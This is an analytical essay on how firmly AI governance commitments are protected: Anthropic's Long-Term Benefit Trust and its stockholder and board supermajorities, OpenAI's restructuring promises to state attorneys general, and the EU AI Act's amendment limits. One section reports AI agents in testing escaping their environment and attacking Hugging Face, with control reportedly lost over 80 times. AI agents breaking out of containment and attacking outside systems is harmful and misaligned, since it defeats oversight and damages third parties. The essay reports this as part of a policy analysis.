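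## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: a rising supermajority

Anthropic's board can rewrite the company's safety policy by an ordinary vote, so how firm the policy is depends on who the directors are. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board must consult about the policy, also has the right to choose most of the directors. The Trust's powers have had much stronger protection than the policy. Under the company charter in force in 2024, removing them required approval from most stockholders and three quarters of the board. The charter also scheduled the required stockholder majority to rise one year after the Trust reached full strength.

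### Five trustees and a special class of stock

Stockholders in an ordinary company elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that these powers push directors to put the stockholders' financial interests first. It was especially worried about this in AI, which could do enormous harm to people who have no contract with the company. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but that legal form only permits directors to weigh a public purpose against profit, and it makes them answerable to nobody except the stockholders.

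Anthropic therefore created a new class of stock, Class T, and issued it to the Trust when it closed its Series C funding round. Only the Trust holds this stock, which lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. Anthropic wanted five trustees who had experience in fields such as AI safety and national security and who had no financial interest in the company. Its board picked the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

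The Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors at the end of 2023, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. It gained the right to elect the third eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The charter would have granted that right by 24 May 2027 at the latest.

The trustees do not run the company. A spokesperson quoted in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023) said that even with its full powers, the Trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. But the board hires the chief executive, so a majority chosen by the Trust could replace him. Investors asked about this after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned within days. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according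 to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024). Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap she thought it could happen there.

### The failsafe

Trustees who choose their own successors could do lasting damage if they became incompetent or came under someone's influence, because no outsider can vote them out. Anthropic also acknowledged that it might have designed the structure badly. It called the Trust an experiment and was not yet ready to recommend it to others. But if stockholders could easily undo the Trust, it would not survive the kind of dispute it exists for, and Anthropic wanted it to be "resilient to end runs while the stakes are high".

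Anthropic expected the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders to agree on most changes to the Trust. For the remaining cases, it wrote "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority increases as the Trust gains power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer adjustments as it gained experience and expected the stakes to rise.

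On this description, the rule makes weakening the Trust harder than strengthening it, without anyone having to classify each proposal. Trustees will usually accept a change that gives them more power and refuse one that takes power away, and a proposal they refuse must meet a higher voting threshold. However, protecting the Trust's power may not protect safety. The trustees might refuse a sensible limit on themselves, or accept a harmful change that doesn't affect their powers.

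### What the 2024 charter required

Anthropic's announcement did not give the size of the supermajorities. In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies on the site AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and published the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change to the Trust either group by group or in a single count of all voting stock, and both routes excluded the Trust's own stock. Both were due to become harder in November 2025.

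| Who had to agree | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group by group: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Group by group: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Group by group: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Or in a single count: all voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| In either case: the board | 75% | 75% |

Preferred stock is the kind that investors receive in funding rounds, and Series A was Anthropic's first round.

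These figures fit Anthropic's description of rising supermajorities only loosely. Until November 2025, the group-by-group route required simple majorities. The bar then rose in a single step, a year after the Trust became able to elect most of the board. During that year, the trustees had their full powers, but stockholders could still use the lower thresholds. The Series A requirement fell very slightly, from more than half to at least half. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to these clauses. He suggested that it might refer instead to the Trust Agreement, a separate, unpublished document.

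Raising the thresholds lets smaller minorities block a change. In the single count, the share of votes needed to block one falls from just over 25% to just over 15%. The effect on the founders would have been larger. If seven founders held equal amounts of stock, four of them could deliver their group's consent before November 2025, but afterwards it would take six, so any two could withhold it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) includes a share register that gives each of the seven co-founders between 241 and 246 million shares, so equal holdings are a fair assumption. But blocking the group-by-group route would not be enough for the founders to save the Trust, because they would also need more than 15% of all the votes to block the single count.

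The charter required the same double approval, from stockholders and the board, for changes to its own article on amendments, so a majority could not use the Hungarian method of lowering the threshold first. Stein-Perlman's account mentions no easier route for changes the trustees favour, so the charter may have made it just as hard to strengthen the Trust as to weaken it.

Stein-Perlman at first suspected that Anthropic could reduce the Trust's seats by amending the article on the composition of the board, which was not among those with the special requirement. He concluded that a clause in the section on Class T stock prevented this. Read literally, the clause also barred Anthropic from disempowering the Trust while the Class T stock existed, and only the Trust could decide to convert that stock, so stockholders would have had no failsafe. He said this reading "seems crazy" and suspected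 that he had misunderstood the clause.

### How many directors can block a change

Three quarters of five directors is 3.75, so four had to approve a change to the Trust and two could block it. With seven directors, three quarters is 5.25, so six must approve a change and two can still block it.

| Board | Votes needed | Votes that block | Trust-elected directors | How many of them must support a change |
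|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five seats, before July 2024 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Five seats, from July 2024 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Five seats, from November 2024 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Seven seats, 2026 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The last column assumes that every other director supports the change and that the Trust has filled all its seats. The seven-seat row also assumes that the 75% rule still applies under the new charter Anthropic adopted in 2026.

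When the Trust had only one director, it could not block an amendment without the support of other directors. From July 2024 it could elect enough directors to block any amendment, though not yet a majority of the board. On a seven-seat board, an amendment the Trust opposed would need the votes of three of the Trust's four directors to pass.

Enlarging the board would end the Trust's majority long before it ended this veto. With eight seats, four Trust-elected directors would be only half the board, but any three of them could still block an amendment. All four together could block one until the board had sixteen members.

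Directors do not have to vote as the trustees wish, because they also have duties to the company and its stockholders. But the trustees can remove a director they elected, so if they learned in time that one planned to vote for an override, they could replace that director before the vote. Their Class T stock entitles them to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

The board requirement therefore undermines the failsafe. Stockholders need the failsafe most when the trustees have gone wrong, but by then the trustees could have filled their board seats with loyal directors, and two of them could block an amendment. After July 2024, stockholders could override determined trustees only if another document let them bypass the board.

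### The unpublished agreement

The Trust Agreement might contain such a route. Stein-Perlman expected most of the stockholders' real power over the Trust to come from that agreement. John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design the Trust, had written with colleagues that the agreement lets the Trust be "enforced" by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. To Stein-Perlman, this sounded like a straightforward way to subvert the trustees.

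The danger of the enforcement clause depends on the trustees' duties. Morley wrote that they must ensure Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. A reader of Stein-Perlman's article asked whether this requires them to ensure the company makes a profit. If it does, stockholders might be able to sue trustees for putting safety too far ahead of revenue. Such a suit would be much harder to win if trustees only have to consider both profit and the mission.

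Stein-Perlman later softened his criticism. An independent person told him that the enforcement clause was normal in Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it, and he remained somewhat suspicious. He also tried to work out who held how many votes, but public information was not enough, partly because only some Series C shares carried votes. He still learned enough to tentatively call the thresholds "super reasonable".

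He kept asking Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let someone he trusted read it and report any serious concerns. He also wanted Anthropic to commit to promptly announcing important changes to the Trust. Neither request was a high priority for him, but he was annoyed that Anthropic boasted about the Trust without showing that it deserved the praise. His change of mind carries some weight because he had gone looking for flaws. But it rested on unverified legal advice and incomplete records, so outsiders have little reason to stop asking for the document.

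Critics also worried about large investors. By May 2024 Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, and TIME questioned whether its structure could withstand pressure from companies of that size. An investor with enough votes could in theory override the trustees, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell its shares once the price rose. One suggested remedy was to weight each stockholder by the square root of its holding, so that a 16% holder would count for only as much as four 1% holders. An investor could get around this rule by splitting its shares among several companies.

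### The new structure of 2026

Anthropic's case for a rising supermajority assumed that it would need fewer adjustments over time. Ten months after the threshold was due to rise, Anthropic sought a major adjustment. On 24 September 2026, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of stock that would give its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most corporate matters. Anthropic went public on 19 November with the structure in place, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* (2026). If the 2024 rules still applied and the new structure altered the Class T provisions, its supporters must have met the higher threshold.

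The prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before a listing, divides the common stock into five classes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) describes how each class votes.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None on general matters, unless the law requires it |
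| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most directors; generally none on other matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders control | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |

Classes T, F and E carry votes but no economic rights. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his reading of the prospectus that Google and Amazon receive Class N stock. This stock lacks ordinary voting rights, which largely resolves the worry that the two companies might outvote the trustees. Their shares can regain those rights, but generally only when they pass to an unaffiliated owner.

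Class F is a single share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven co-founders, including the chief executive, has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share, so any four can decide most questions, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). Some decisions need a larger share of the co-founders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic* (2026). If the co-founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A holders.

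*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors, while the founders' 50.1% of the votes decides the other three. Mowshowitz adds that one of the Trust's four seats is "trickier". If the old 75% rule survives, the Trust would keep its veto despite this complication, because two directors are enough.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The Trust keeps its seats, and Class A holders elect the other directors. The board then divides into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies once used such terms to resist hostile takeovers, because they prevent a buyer from replacing the whole board at once.

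Anthropic has also planned for the possible loss of the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone not committed to the mission acquired the stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This safeguard is weaker than the Trust, which Anthropic created because it thought the public benefit form was not enough.

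### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through Class F, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the failsafe still exists, but the founders and employees can use it without the consent of outside investors, which the 2024 group-by-group route also required.

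Press accounts support part of this reading. Class E votes only on limited matters. Before the listing, stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit* (2026) reported that Anthropic intended the employees' shares to have the deciding vote on certain questions. Changes to the Trust would be an obvious candidate. Libnanews confirms that the Class T arrangements have their own conditions for amendment but does not list them. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from a variety of parties, which could mean founders and employees together, or a broader group.

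The founders would need allies if the old thresholds still applied. If Class F carried its usual 50.1% in the single count, the founders would need another 34.9 points, about 70% of all the other votes, to reach 85%. Class E votes could help close that gap, depending on how the charter weighs them.

The board's role is a stronger reason to doubt Mowshowitz's claim. If changes to the Trust still need approval from three quarters of the directors, the founders and employees cannot make them alone. Even with the support of the three directors outside the Trust's control, they would need three of the four directors the Trust controls. Mowshowitz is right only if the 2026 charter dropped that requirement or gave stockholders a way to bypass the board. His claim is plausible, but the accounts of the prospectus do not confirm either change.

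If such a route exists, the Trust is weakest when the founders and their staff agree. Employees might restrain the founders, since many joined a company that advertised its caution. According to Mowshowitz, Class E votes also depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. This favours people who have given up some personal gain, although their charities still receive more if the share price rises. But at OpenAI, TIME recounts, staff with valuable equity joined the pressure campaign that brought the chief executive back.

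Mowshowitz expects the Trust to gain power later. Class E expires together with Class F, so the alliance he describes would lose its special votes once too few founders remained. He thinks the Trust would then run Anthropic, but he considers it a good governance body and not one concerned with AI safety.

### Power the trustees may not use

The possibility of an override may affect the Trust even if stockholders never carry one out. If trustees expect to lose their powers as soon as they elect a difficult director, they may elect an easier one, and outsiders would see only an ordinary appointment.

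How much this threat matters depends on who could carry it out. Under the 2024 charter, investors alone could not credibly threaten the trustees, because the trustees' own directors could block the amendment. Under the new charter, founders and employees could make a credible threat if Mowshowitz is right. The trustees have no money at stake, which makes them harder to intimidate than most directors. But they may want to save their influence for a more serious issue, so each concession could seem sensible at the time.

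The trustees were slow to use their power at first. They had planned to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. One of the original five trustees left in December 2023 and another in April 2024, and Stein-Perlman found it "pretty concerning" that the Trust had not replaced them. A departed director's seat also remained empty. Fear of an override could explain these delays, but so could the difficulty of finding qualified people willing to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

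Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is a more important case. By then the Trust had been entitled to elect a majority of the board for more than a year. Trustees who considered the pledge essential could have tried to replace directors who voted to remove it, but they may have agreed with the company that a unilateral pause would do no good. If so, the Trust's protection worked as designed without preserving the pledge, because the supermajority requirement protects the trustees' power to choose directors but does not govern how they use it.

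Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas who spoke to Stokel-Walker, calls the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He thinks the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He also has not seen any explicit requirement that decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model go to the board. If managers can make such a decision themselves, the trustees may be able to respond only by replacing directors after the release.

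## OpenAI: changes that need notice to, or consent from, outsiders

Anthropic's Trust depends on trustees, directors and stockholders, who are all part of the company's own structure. OpenAI also relied on internal controls until it restructured in October 2025, when the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained promises about how it would govern itself. OpenAI must notify them before it changes some of those promises, but they have very little power to block a change.

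### The cap on investors' profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors.

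The nonprofit's board could agree new terms with investors, and no outsider had a vote. One internal safeguard was that only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The cap was still probably easier to raise than to lower. Investors would presumably have had to agree to a lower cap on returns from money they had already invested, but they had no reason to refuse a higher one. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the terms so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment passes 600 times within ten years.

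The 2025 restructuring removed the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued the stake at $130 billion. If OpenAI is ever worth $10 trillion, a 26% stake will be worth $2.6 trillion and the other owners will keep the rest. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received everything above the investors' limits. But if OpenAI had done only moderately well, investors might never have reached those limits, and the nonprofit might have received little.

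### The arguments over the restructuring

OpenAI's main argument was that it needed far more capital than anyone had foreseen in 2019, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. Sam Altman, its chief executive, added in May 2025 that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors. That month a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations was asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions" about the company's commitment to its founding principles. By then OpenAI had also dropped its first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. A statement from Senator Chris Coons's office, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with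 OpenAI* (2025), welcomed the final deal for keeping a nonprofit in control and giving the company flexibility to compete. The foundation can also spend its new wealth sooner than it could have spent profits above a distant cap.

Critics accept that last point but think the deal is bad. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates at two AI safety groups, calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public". The cap would have limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. Critics also doubt that the foundation will use its control, because most of its directors also run the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that about two months after the deal, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director held shares. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer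 (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to do so when it fired Altman in 2023, but it failed.

The financial argument depends on how large OpenAI becomes, which nobody knows. The argument about control is easier to examine because the attorneys general put most of the terms in writing.

### What OpenAI may change, and whom it must tell

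Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she required before issuing a "Statement of No Objection". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. His office and OpenAI signed a closely matching agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

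The table gives the position under the California agreement. Class N is a special class of stock that only the foundation holds.

| Term | Approval inside OpenAI | Attorney general's role | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Foundation, in writing | 21 days' notice | While the foundation holds Class N stock |
| Company's mission matches the foundation's | Foundation, in writing | 21 days' notice | No end date, but the foundation's veto ends if it gives up Class N |
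| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | No specific requirement | Neither notice nor consent | No end date |
| Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Foundation's board | Advance notice of material changes, with no set period | No end date |
| Contract gives the committee approval over the company's safety actions | Foundation and company | A prompt copy of material amendments | No end date given |
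| Committee's chair stays off the company's board | No specific requirement | Neither notice nor consent | No end date |

None of these changes expressly requires the attorney general's consent. The duty to put the mission first on safety, which Not For Private Gain considers the most important concession, has some of the weakest procedural protection. OpenAI had to write the duty into the company's charter, but California has no specific right to be told if it is removed. Delaware may have a stronger claim to notice, because the Delaware Department of Justice lists a general promise of advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Removing the duty would seem to qualify, unless that phrase only summarizes the 21-day rule.

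The charter provisions quoted in the memorandum require a class vote but not a supermajority. As long as the foundation holds its Class N stock, the company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, amend the corporate governance guidelines, sell the business or create most new kinds of stock that can vote on directors. The foundation must also approve any charter or bylaw change that would harm its special rights more than other stockholders'. These approvals come from a single stockholder, whereas a change to Anthropic's Trust needed high percentages of stockholders and directors.

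That stockholder acts through its board, which overlaps heavily with the company's. The computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and the agreement gave the foundation a year to have a second such director. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* counts eleven foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. If the foundation decides by simple majority, six of those nine can give its consent to a proposal they already supported as directors of the company. The class vote protects the mission much better from outside investors than from the directors.

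### How much a notice requirement protects

The 21-day rule works as a waiting period, which starts only when the foundation has given Bonta's office all the material facts. His office can hire experts at the foundation's expense. If Bonta objects, he has to persuade OpenAI or go to court. If he does nothing, the change goes ahead, whereas a change that required his consent would not.

The memorandum has no expiry date, and California can veto ending it, since neither party can terminate it without the other's written consent. How much this protects the individual terms depends on how a court reads them. If the directors' duty is a continuing promise, OpenAI would breach the agreement by deleting the duty, and only the attorney general could release the company from that promise. But the agreement describes the terms as steps OpenAI will take as part of the restructuring, and its notice clauses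 imply that OpenAI can change some of them later. A court could therefore decide that OpenAI may delete the duty without telling California. The parties agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle such disputes.

The notice rules are partly asymmetric. OpenAI must warn California before it reduces the rights of the Class N stock, but not before it increases them. It must report material changes to the committee's authority in either direction. OpenAI cannot end the agreement that contains these rules without California's consent, so it needs more agreement to remove the warning requirement than to make the change the warning covers. The same clause prevents a later attorney general who thinks the terms too weak from strengthening them without OpenAI's agreement, although the state keeps its ordinary powers to sue.

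### An outsider instead of a supermajority

The directors who vote under an internal supermajority rule may all profit from the same launch. An attorney general owns no shares in OpenAI, so one official's refusal can be a stronger safeguard than several directors' votes, but the official needs enough information, time and willingness to act.

California also has an interest in OpenAI's success. OpenAI's first promise in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in the state, and the opening paragraphs say the company brings California more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state had attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn a projected state deficit into a surplus. An attorney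 general who forces OpenAI to slow down may therefore hurt the state's budget, and has to answer to its voters.

A 21-day window might be long enough to notice that a change is dangerous, but it is also short for preparing a case against a company with OpenAI's resources. Jennings took more than a year to review the restructuring, and Bonta said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had spent a year and a half on it. An attorney general might also let a small weakening pass to save political capital for opposing a larger one, as Anthropic's trustees might.

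### The committee's record

The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so the company cannot remove this check just by raising the thresholds in its safety policy. It would also have to persuade the committee not to object, or get the foundation's board to reduce the committee's authority after notifying the attorneys general.

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had held up releases on other occasions, and that he had met no pushback. This is the best available evidence that the arrangement restrains the company, and it partly answers Weissman's complaint. But Kolter's public account did not explain what the committee had objected to, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped something dangerous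 or asked for a few more days of testing.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has enough help. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to support their oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or explained which decisions count as safety and security. This leaves the people the committee is supposed to check largely in charge of deciding what counts.

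### Rewriting the safety rules after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models were still in testing, so the breach did not depend on a release. Staff had missed or misjudged several warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The committee has authority over model development as well as release, but it can do little about dangers that nobody reports, and outsiders do not know whether anyone told it about these events.

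OpenAI responded partly by rewriting its rules. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, left the safeguards for "critical", the highest level of dangerous capability, to a later update that OpenAI intended to make before any model reached that level. On 18 August, with its unreleased model Astra close to the critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced that update. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI later designated Astra critical before finishing the new text. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising safeguards at the moment it needed them, but credits OpenAI with slowing its training in the meantime.

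The measures OpenAI has announced since then mostly tighten its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and moniters every internal deployment that uses tools. It also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's internal advisory group "may" review decisions about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the committee may oversee them, so it is unclear how many of these decisions will reach the foundation's directors.

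Neither attorney general's published terms specifically require notice when OpenAI rewrites the Preparedness Framework, whether to strengthen or weaken it. The company could relax its new rules once attention fades, without the delay that applies to the Class N stock. The committee might be able to block such a change under its contract, depending on the unpublished wording. The 2026 revision was mainly a response to lax controls, so it doesn't show what the committee would do if the company asked for weaker rules.

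OpenAI had already created a separate, weaker set of rules. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice, much as Anthropic had done. The newer document omits the Preparedness Framework's requirement that OpenAI stop further development of a model with critical capabilities. It also applies mainly to models released outside the company, and under it OpenAI "may" seek outside input on tests. OpenAI's legal risk under SB 53 comes from breaking this weaker framework, which can bring penalties.

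A company can also weaken a rule by interpreting it loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own safety plan. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. A representative of Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". The notice rules would not have helped, because nobody had proposed an amendment.

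### The attorney general goes to court

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach in September 2026 and served a subpoena around the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company and the foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. It also cites an admission by OpenAI that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

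The lawsuit shows that California's economic interest in OpenAI did not stop its attorney general from suing. It provides less evidence about the 2025 agreement. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, which Bonta could have brought even if he had never negotiated with OpenAI. He also acted in response to harm, four months after the attack, whereas the notice rules are meant to let him act before a change takes effect.

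The dispute over information may matter more for those rules. Under the agreement, senior OpenAI officials must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must provide timely information about its operations. Yet California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta and published detailed reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

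Bonta wants an injunction, civil penalties and any profits that OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. The penalties are $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation, which is small for a company of this size unless the court counts a great many violations. An injunction could have more effect, because if a judge ordered specific safeguards, OpenAI would need the court's permission to relax them. That is much closer to an outside veto than the notice it owes now.

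### If OpenAI sells shares to the public

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no change that had triggered the 21-day rule and no amendment to the company's charter since the restructuring, so a listing could be the rule's first test. The company would need the foundation's written approval to create most new stock that can vote on directors, and the foundation would have to notify the attorneys general before agreeing to reduce its Class N rights. But selling shares that can't vote on directors might not reduce those rights, so it might not require notice. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that the foundation's powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

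EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, has asked Bonta to go further. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, one of its members urges him to "revisit his agreement" before a stock market listing. Bonta cannot rewrite the agreement alone. But he relied on what OpenAI told him when he made it, and he reserved all his legal rights, so he could challenge the company if that information proved false.

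The foundation can also give up its Class N stock by a decision of its board. It would then lose both its power to appoint the company's directors and its written approval rights. This would probably count as a change of control, in which case the attorneys general would have 21 days to decide whether to go to court.

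## The EU AI Act: a regulator that may not lower protection

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can amend parts of the EU's AI Act, whereas California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court but cannot change the law he enforces. EU lawmakers gave the Commission this power so that the Act could keep up with the technology, but for several kinds of change they barred it from lowering the overall level of protection. This limit does not bind the lawmakers themselves, who in the summer of 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems by twelve to sixteen months.

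### How the Commission can amend the Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats two groups of AI systems as "high-risk". The first is AI in products such as lifts and toys, where a failure could endanger people. The second is systems with a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must set up a process for managing its risks, test it and document how it works.

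The Commission can change the list by delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements "non-essential" parts of a law under a power granted in that law. Ordinary legislation, by contrast, needs the approval of both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Smuha (2025) notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the Commission can update the annexes but not the list of AI practices that the Act prohibits outright.

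*Article 97* of the Act sets out how the Commission adopts delegated acts. The Commission must first consult experts from every member state, and once it adopts an act, it must notify Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the act takes effect without their approval. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, but acts already in force remain valid.

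The Commission follows this procedure whether it tightens the law or loosens it. The difference lies in what it must show first.

### Adding a use and removing one

Article 7 covers changes to the list in Annex III, and Article 6 covers exemptions for systems that have a listed use but pose no significant risk. A company can claim an exemption if, for example, its system performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment. It cannot claim one for a system that profiles people. The table compares the conditions in the official text from the Council of the EU.

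| Change | May or must the Commission act? | What it must show | Ban on lowering overall protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or modify a listed use | May | The use is in an area Annex III already covers, and its risk at least equals that of systems already listed | None |
| Remove a listed system | May | The system no longer poses any significant risk | Yes, counting protection under all EU law |
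| Add or modify an exemption | May | Concrete and reliable evidence that some systems with listed uses pose no significant risk | Yes, counting protection under the AI Act |
| Delete an exemption | Must | Concrete and reliable evidence that protection depends on the deletion | Yes, counting protection under the AI Act |

Article 7 makes it hard to remove uses from the list, but it also restricts additions. Suppose a use poses a significant risk, but a smaller one than every other use on the list. The Commission cannot add it if it is unlisted, because the risk is too small by comparison, and cannot remove it if it is listed, because the risk is still significant. The Commission also cannot add a use from outside the listed areas, however dangerous it is. Article 7 therefore makes the existing list hard to change in either direction, with an extra condition for removal.

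The rules on exemptions favour protection more clearly. The Commission may create an exemption if the evidence supports it, but it must delete one if protection requires it. The Commission would break the law by ignoring evidence that a deletion was needed, whereas a company with a harmless system has no right to a new exemption.

Article 7 leaves room for a workaround because it treats modifying a use like adding one. If the Commission rewrote the entry on hiring to leave out some tools, it could call this a modification and avoid the ban on lowering protection. Opponents would answer that the Commission had removed those tools from the list, which requires the stricter test. They would probably have the better argument, since the condition for removal refers to "high-risk AI systems" and not to whole entries.

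Article 7 also makes some mistakes hard to correct. The Commission can remove a system from the list only if it "no longer" poses a significant risk. That wording fits a system that has become safer more clearly than one that lawmakers should never have listed.

### The compute threshold

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, which they can meet by following the EU's code of practice. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

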